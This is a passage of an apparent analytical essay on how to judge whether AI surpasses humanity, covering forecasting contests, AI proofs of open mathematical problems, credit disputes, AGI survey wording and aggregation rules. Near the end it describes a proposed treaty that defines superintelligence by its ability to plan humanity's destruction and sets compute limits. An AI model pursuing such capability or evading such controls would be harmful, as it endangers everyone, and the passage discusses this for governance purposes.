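But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster is able to know. If the best forecasters give one candidate a 60% chance in each of a hundred elections, their floor is 0.24. A better analyst, by reading every local newspaper, might be able to tell that the chance is really 90% in half of the elections and 30% in the other half. That analyst's floor would be 0.15, the average of 0.09 and 0.21. Nobody can measure the lowest possible floor from human scores, because a crowd that is missing information looks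 like one that has reached the limit until someone scores better.

Machines may be able to find more information than people. De Neufville, who doubted a year earlier that language models were suited to forecasting at all, describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. An AI can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week. More reading will lower the forecasting error if people fall short because they lack time, but not if they fall short because nobody can know such things as whether a general will lose his nerve.

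Alexander takes the prediction seriously but relies on the trend. Bots had been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. At that rate, they would rise from 31 in July 2026 to about 42 by July 2027, six points above the Pros. The bots drew level four years before August 2030, which was at one point the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021).

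Both sides of the dispute expected the bots to reach the human level, so this result does not settle it. The pause between spring and summer 2026, when the bots improved by one point, does not settle it either, because it might be noise or the start of a plateau at the human level.

A lasting lead would settle the disagreement, once the two sides agreed how large a lead counts as "meaningful". The spring scores varied by about 18 points from question to question. At that spread, a tournament would need around 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of one point, but only about 100 to detect a lead of five. A five-point lead would mean the bots gave about 5% more probability to what actually happened. If bots led by five points or more over several hundred geopolitical questions, against a team of Pros with tools fixed in advance, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong.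 They would look right if the lead stayed near zero through 2028 while models kept improving at everything else. Alexander expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

The money that bots make is less useful evidence. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Beating market prices shows that their error was above the error floor. But a bot can search hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes that a good human forecaster would also have spotted, given the time. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

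### How far this is from all of humanity

The human teams in these contests are small. Metaculus used ten Pros and ForecastBench used 39 superforecasters, all of whom had chosen to spend their time on forecasting websites. The teams lacked people with inside knowledge, such as a finance minister who knew what the budget would contain. Even the largest prediction markets attract people who enjoy betting and leave out most of those with relevant knowledge. Inviting everyone wouldn't solve this, just as adding 264 weaker bots didn't improve the bot team. Somebody would have to organise the contributions of eight billion people, as Krush did for 50,000, and nobody knows how accurate the result would be.

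If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the error floor, forecasting is also a poor way to measure large differences in ability. A physicist can't predict the roll of a fair die any better than a child can. Where chance decides most of the outcome, an AI could be far more capable than any group of people and still only tie with ten Pros. A question that used forecasting as its only test might therefore resolve No long after AI had overtaken humanity at nearly everything else.

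The human side also uses more AI every year. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use it to find information and to supplement their own analysis. Bots trade on the markets, so market prices are no longer purely human judgements, and an AI that beats them may be beating other AIs. AI also draws on the markets' judgement. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI matched the market's accuracy on US interest-rate decisions, but the AI's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Without a frozen baseline, both sides combine human and machine judgement, and such a baseline would be hard to enforce when the questions concern next month's news.

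Forecasting is one skill, and the tournaments test a narrow version of it. Most of their questions resolve within months and ask only whether something will happen. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what a stock market would do if a particular party won an election. Specialists told Alexander that AI was probably still behind superforecasters on such questions.

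People and machines have both done badly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Estimating the chance of a proof is a different ability from finding one.

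## Open problems and the pace of research

A forecasting tournament or a Go match compares a machine only with the human team that somebody assembled, but an open problem, meaning a well-posed question that specialists have published as unsolved, compares it with everyone who has tried to solve it. For example, mathematicians have tried and failed for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, so nobody has to estimate how well they would do. A machine that proves it has outdone all of them, and it can't have copied the proof from its training data.

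Mathematics suits this kind of test because a computer can check a proof. A new theory of inflation or a new treatment for depression might take decades to confirm.

### Checking a proof

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof was roughly 17 million lines of code, with no explanatory paper. No referee could read that much, but the code is in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier steps or a few axioms, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

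The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof a day later. They applied four checks that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on 12 November, as 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes:

- Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib, which many specialists had examined.
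- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, although this takes about 100 GB of memory.
- Did anyone alter a definition or slip in an extra axiom? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a fresh copy of Mathlib's statement and found no difference.
- Could Lean itself be wrong? Several separately written kernels rechecked the proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

Software can't decide whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and writes this as "above every number there are primes p and q that differ by at most 2". Lean would accept a very short proof of this statement, because p and q could be the same prime.

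The original question can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an earlier AI system that worked on a conjecture about "density" by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system disproved the conjecture under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open.

### The results of 2026 and their denominators

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a limit Erdős proposed in 1946 on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that in September, another OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time.

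Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Grigori Perelman had solved a third, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003. A November report by Yam News lists the rest as still open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of the Yang–Mills problem. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

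The exact wording matters even for these problems. Genewein and colleagues describe the Navier–Stokes proof as covering the forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize rules allow such a force, but a proof that includes one does not necessarily settle the case without it.

We can also learn little about an AI's ability from a list of solved problems unless we know how many others it attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce successes but not failures. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results and put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the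 success rate 2%.

In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that, of the 372 problems, OpenAI classed 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

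| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution or progress | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent $1,700 to $17,000 on each full solution.

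The 372 results are not independent. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after release because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for research at this level. One of the most important results, about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release.

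### Curated sets of problems

OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems, so another company can't compare its success rate with OpenAI's. Independent testers have therefore assembled fixed lists. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes one such list, Open Problems, which held 50 problems after an expansion in July. Each problem has a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their 668 positions. Nobody had found one until this year, although a computer can check such a grid in moments.

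Most open problems require a general proof rather than an object that a program can check, so they don't fit this format. Some problems in the set may be impossible, since nobody knows whether the required object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch's estimate that 10% to 40% of them have no solution of the required kind.

The list also keeps changing. Epoch has removed one problem because it no longer seemed notable enough, two because their checking programs would have misjudged correct answers, and one because any counterexample might be too large to check. So a forecast about the percentage solved could come true because Epoch deleted a hard problem.

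*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids some of these difficulties by requiring proofs in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

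The budget affected even that small score. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for Astra, so the testers used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. After correcting the costs, they found that a third solution had cost $405, which was over budget, so they didn't count it.

The disallowed solution was to a question from 1931 that was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. The question concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra disproved this conjecture.

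With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The scores may understate its mathematical ability, because it could find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

### What a solution shows

People score zero on any list of unsolved problems, because the list leaves out everything they have solved. A machine that solves two of 68 such problems has therefore outperformed people on those two, though it has failed at the other 66. The result doesn't measure how well the machine would do on the millions of questions that people have already answered, many of them outside mathematics.

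The two solutions are more impressive if people had already tried hard to solve the problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. Such a problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody has seriously tried to solve it.

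According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding solutions that people had already published. By contrast, Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a problem that mathematicians had studied before an amateur solved it with ChatGPT. Tao thinks the mathematicians had all "made a slight wrong turn at move one".

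The unit distance conjecture is much stronger evidence. In a comment published by OpenAI, Noga Alon said it was fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI, but he and Adamczewski call the solutions to this and two other famous Erdős problems a "watershed moment".

AI also starts from what people have already proved, as human mathematicians do. The unit distance counterexample uses tools from algebraic number theory, a field that people built over two centuries, so the AI's own contribution might be small. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a minor change to an existing method can solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

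Solving problems is also only part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom write that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than solving it. A set of open problems can't test this skill, because somebody has already asked the questions.

### Who gets the credit

A forecast about which problems AI will solve needs a rule for dividing the credit when a person and an AI solve one together. In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, relayed by MoveTheNeedle.news, he steered the search, starting with an easier version of the problem, and Claude supplied a key idea near the end. The proof therefore isn't evidence that AI could have done it without a mathematician.

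Epoch AI changed its rule this year for crediting AI with solutions. It used to credit AI only if AI found the solution on its own or the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. In August it credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23, because one of the authors said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix found by a team of three people and Claude.

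In September, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI. It relabelled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. The number of problems credited to AI could therefore rise without AI solving anything new.

Questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Axios reports that researchers now wonder whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on their own unpublished discoveries.

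Anthropic faced a similar dispute in biology. In September it said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, who called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

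Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If people did guide the search more, Claude's share of the discovery is smaller than it seemed, even without any copying. Outsiders can't determine how much people guided it without a full record of the agents' instructions. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of its October results.

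### Human effort and a fair control

To compare an AI with the people who failed to solve a problem before it, we would need to know how much work those people did. Counting papers on the problem gives a lower bound, because mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts. Surveying specialists would catch more of those attempts, though people forget how long they spent.

Even a famous problem may have received less attention than its age suggests. Suppose 500 mathematicians have each spent three months on the unit distance conjecture. That is 125 person-years of work, compared with the 300,000 that the group in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence would spend. Solving the problem would then show that AI can do better than a modest amount of human work spread over 80 years, which is much easier than doing better than that group.

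The machine's effort is easier to count. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, and an earlier TechSpot headline says 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as 440 people work in a year. Nobody knows what 440 specialists could have done in a year with the same money.

First Proof uses questions that mathematicians had recently solved in their own research but never posted online, so the history of human work on them is better known. In the first round, in February, OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) adds that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in one week.

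A fair control would give several such departments the week. They would have the same literature as the AI, but they could not use AI or contact the people who wrote the questions. The organisers could then grade all the proofs without knowing who wrote each one, as the referees did with AI proofs in the second round. This would still compare AI with a department rather than with humanity, but the human score would at least come from an experiment.

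Another control is to compare AI and people on the same budget. One full run of *FrontierMath Erdős* cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university $100,000 a year, the same sum buys about ten weeks of one person's time, and few mathematicians would expect a postdoc to solve two of Bloom's problems in that time. This doesn't show that AI is the better mathematician, because the problems are ones that people had already found hard.

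A symmetrical test would also use the problems AI has failed to solve. OpenAI's model made no announced progress on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems in October. If mathematicians working without AI solved 50 of those over the following year, people would still have abilities the model lacked. If they solved none, while newer models solved hundreds, the case that AI had passed the whole profession would be much stronger. The test would require a public list of the failures and a way to stop the mathematicians from consulting AI.

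### Papers, patents and disruption

Forecasters could count what the world's research institutions produce instead of choosing particular problems. Papers and patents are the easiest to count, but counting gives each one the same weight. OpenAI's October release would add 722 papers to AI's total, while the Riemann proof would add none because it came without a paper.

Patents also have a legal problem. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, so the number of US patents naming an AI as inventor will stay at zero, no matter what AI invents.

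The disruption index tries to measure whether a paper changes the direction of its field. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017. It sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper in question (a), those that cite both it and the works in its reference list (b), and those that cite only the works in its reference list (c):

disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and four cite only the older works, the score is (6 − 2) / 12, or about 0.33. The score ranges from 1, when every later paper cites only the new paper, to −1, when every later paper cites both.

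In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers. Average scores fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined. If AI reversed such a long decline, that might look like a sign of superior intelligence.

But the score doesn't always match a paper's importance. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham scores −0.22, although it made quantum calculations practical for chemists and helped win Kohn a Nobel Prize. Its score is low because later papers cited it alongside the earlier work it built on.

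Critics argue that changes in how people cite account for much of the decline. Reference lists have grown longer, which gives later papers more chances to cite something on the list and lowers the score. In *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) found that missing references also distort the score. If a database has no references for a paper, b and c are zero, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Old records lack references more often, which makes old papers look more disruptive. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline remains after they allow for this.

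An AI developer could raise its papers' scores by shortening their reference lists. The Riemann proof might get a perfect score if a database listed it without references, whether or not it deserved one.

### Research productivity and time to a solution

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measure how much progress each researcher produces. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) defines

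research productivity = yearly growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly improvement in something useful, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. By 2014, maintaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, had therefore fallen by almost 7% a year.

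The formula may not show whether AI reverses this fall in productivity, because it treats spending on AI as spending on people. A chip company that spends $200,000 on computing is counted as having hired about one more researcher. If AI did most of the thinking but used a lot of computing, measured productivity could keep falling.

Measuring progress as a percentage growth rate can also make steady research appear to slow down. If each year's research adds ten units to a total, growth is 10% when the total is 100 but only 1% when it is 1,000. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in the wider economy grows more like this. Chip progress also depends on factories that take years to build, and companies partly planned their investments to keep pace with Moore's law. So the measure combines the quality of people's ideas with budgets, physical limits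 and industry targets.

The time from a problem to its solution has similar weaknesses. It can fall sharply without a matching rise in intelligence. The mumps vaccine took about four years in the 1960s, which was exceptionally fast. In 2020, the United States authorised Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine 342 days after the virus's genome was published. Development was faster in 2020 because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run in sequence, and the virus was so common that trials quickly produced results.

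Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome was published. By the bottleneck formula, an AI that designed it instantly would have made the whole process less than 1% faster. But scientists had already spent decades working out how to build such a vaccine, and AI might have shortened that work considerably, so the measured speedup depends on whether the earlier research is counted.

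### AI's part in AI research

AI companies have begun to estimate how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate could be wrong if they overrate work by a similar model. A simple check would be for researchers to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

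Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up the work. Suppose a team completes 74 projects a month, and Claude begins to lead 26 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 26% of the 100 projects, but the team's own work is no faster. If Claude had instead taken over 26% of the team's previous work, and supervising it took no time, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of at most 1.35 times.

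Google DeepMind looked at results instead, and in October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

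Moore's law shows why a steady trend is hard to interpret. Chips improved at the same rate for decades while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. If AI research is also getting harder, AI might be doing a growing share of the work just to keep the index rising at its old rate. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That could be true even if the overall trend had not changed.

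The AI Futures Project tries to estimate how much AI speeds up research. Its scenario *AI 2027* defines the speed-up as a multiplier. At 1.5, a lab makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

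It is difficult to estimate how fast a lab would have moved without AI, because nobody can observe the same lab in the same month both with and without it. To measure this, the lab would have to ban AI from a random selection of its projects for long enough to see the results. METR tried this with individual programming tasks, but many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

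## Writing a question that can be resolved

A forecaster has to choose the people, tasks, judges and date before anyone can settle whether AI will exceed humanity. Surveys show that seemingly minor differences in wording can move the forecast date by decades.

### How wording moves the date

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the survey's main question. Some researchers gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts asked both groups to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself,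 such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

In the combined forecasts, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but didn't reach a 50% chance for every occupation until 2116. These dates make little sense together if an occupation is made up of tasks, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap but suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have associated physical work with occupations but not with tasks, or taken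 adoption into account despite the instructions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) had found a similar gap in an earlier survey, so this one wasn't a fluke.

The answer format also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers in which year the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecast time until a 50% chance was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second.

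Newer surveys use different definitions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be graded, describes a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. In spring 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. But in a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

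The date for "every cognitive task" is 20 years earlier than the date for 90% of them, even though it is a harder standard. This is probably because different people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* roughly describes the people behind the 2030 date as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate, but success over one year doesn't show that they are right about 2030.

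| Survey | What AI has to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | every task / every occupation | 2061 / 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | every task / every occupation | 2060 / 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every task / every occupation | 2047 / 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | every cognitive task | 2030 |
| LEAP, 2026 | 90% of non-physical work, with a cost limit | 2050 |

Better definitions would therefore remove only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

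A precise question makes forecasters' mistakes visible, even though it doesn't make their forecasts accurate. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved one in three years. By contrast, Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich grades past predictions every year and requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but the AGI prediction doesn't state any conditions.

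### Metaculus's lists of tasks

Metaculus avoids defining intelligence by listing things an AI must do. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its criteria for "weakly general AI". A single system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to
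- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

AI has reached the scores in the middle two conditions. Models passed 90% on a large Winograd test in 2022, and GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. But a developer that trains on much of the internet would struggle to show that its training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. The Turing test is harder to judge. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, but nobody can now win the Loebner Prize, which was last held in 2019.

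The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) was still open in late October 2025, with a median forecast of October 2027. In Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader bet against the 2025 date because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement and the rule that one unified system must do everything. Few developers have a reason to teach a chatbot a 1984 video game, so the date the question resolves may depend more on someone's interest in the game than on AI's abilities.

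Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* contains Metaculus's harder list of criteria, for "general AI". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, have robotic skills good enough to assemble a model Ferrari, and achieve 90% accuracy on a set of programming problems. It must also answer multiple-choice questions in many subjects, averaging at least 90% overall and scoring at least 75% in each.

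Leading models have averaged over 90% on these questions since 2024, but errors in the dataset may put the 75% minimum out of reach. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked part of the dataset in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that answered every virology question correctly could still score below 75% because the answer key would mark some correct answers wrong.

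Critics object that both lists are collections of narrow tasks, and that doing them all wouldn't show general intelligence. A developer could train one network on exactly these tasks and it would count as a unified system. Defenders reply that a single system that can do such different things could probably do many others. Traders on the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76% chance that the winning system won't deserve the name AGI, though only seven people had traded.

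Both questions also let developers decide the outcome, because they accept a "confident credible statement" that a system meets the criteria. Musk's November post that superintelligence had "unequivocally" arrived was confident, so whether it counted would depend on whether it was credible. In a dispute over weak AGI, the question's author and two experts chosen by the author would vote.

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) extends the series to superintelligence, meaning AI that can do "any task humans can perform in 2021" at least as well as the best people in each field. The AI may take up to seven days to learn a task, and the examples include professional sport, psychotherapy and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Specifying 2021 fixes the list of tasks. But the AI is compared with the best individuals, so it could qualify without being able to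 match a large organisation.

In October 2025, the median forecast put superintelligence about 33 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives mid-2030, although medians don't strictly add. That is close to Musk's forecast for when AI will surpass all humanity. The question resolves by widespread agreement in the media and among historians, which could take decades, especially if the disagreement between Musk and Marcus is typical.

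### Expert panels and legal definitions

An expert panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in October 2025, they announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, so both companies had a financial interest in the verdict. They did not name the panel's members or describe a test in the announcement. Anyone forecasting the verdict would therefore have had to predict whether OpenAI would declare AGI, who would be on the panel and how they would define AGI.

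A law meant to prevent superintelligence must also apply before anyone builds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt its development, has drafted a treaty that defines superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, and nobody could enforce the treaty after a system had demonstrated it.

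The treaty's practical limits are on computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval for runs above 10^22, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Inspectors could apply these rules today because they can count chips and check how owners use them.

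A training run's size is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as their proposed limit allows, yet few people would call the model superintelligent. They set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much computing would be dangerous. Algorithms also improve each year, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models. The limit could work as a safety measure, but it would be a poor way to decide whether Musk's forecast had come true.

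Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with the "precursor" traits it lists. Regulators could look for these traits before superintelligence existed. But *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason in November, argues that the bill would cover existing systems.

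### Choosing an aggregation rule

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, which measures AI's margin over human experts in each family of tasks, combines the margins into a figure called coverage:

coverage = families in which AI's margin is at least the required minimum / all families tested

Suppose that AI is clearly superior in 17 of 20 families. Its coverage is 17/20, or 85%.

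| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| AI wins at least 80% of families | Yes |
| AI wins at least 95% of families | No, because it needs 19 |
| AI wins every family | No |
| AI has the higher average score | depends on the size of its defeats |

If AI leads by 10 points in each of the 17 families and trails by 25 in each of the other three, its average lead is 4.75 points. If it trails by 60 in each of those three instead, it is behind by half a point on average.

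The Kardashev-style scale requires 95% coverage and also a win in every family, which makes the 95% redundant. The paper acknowledges this and says it keeps the figure as a reminder. However, in its proof that a certain kind of self-improving AI will eventually become superintelligent, 95% is enough. An AI that lost one family in 20 would therefore count as superintelligent in the proof but not under the definition.

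The required share of tasks can change the date as much as the wording of a survey can. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. Requiring every task would presumably make the date later still. AI Impacts (2014) points out that the first machine to match people at every skill would be far better than them at many, so it might seem "very super-human".

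An every-family rule is also sensitive to luck. Suppose AI is truly better in all 20 families, by three standard errors in each, and needs a measured margin of two. Random variation gives it an 84% chance of passing each family, so if the results are independent, its chance of passing all 20 is

0.84^20 ≈ 3%

An AI with a true lead of three standard errors in every family would win about 17 of the 20 families on average, so a score of 17 could come from an AI that is superior at everything. Under the 80% rule, it would pass about four times out of five. With four times as many tasks in each family, its lead would be six standard errors, and it would almost certainly win all 20. The every-family rule therefore requires a large test.

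On a large test, even a tiny lead can produce a large margin, because the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose AI leads by one point out of 100, and the gap between AI and people has a standard deviation of 10 points from task to task. With 25 tasks its margin is 0.5, but with 400 it is 2, which counts as a win. A good rule should therefore also require a minimum lead in points.

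The result also depends on how the testers define the families. If they split each of the three families that AI lost into three smaller ones, and AI lost all nine, it would win 17 of 26, or 65%, and fail the 80% rule. They should therefore define the families before anyone knows which ones AI will win.

### An illustrative question

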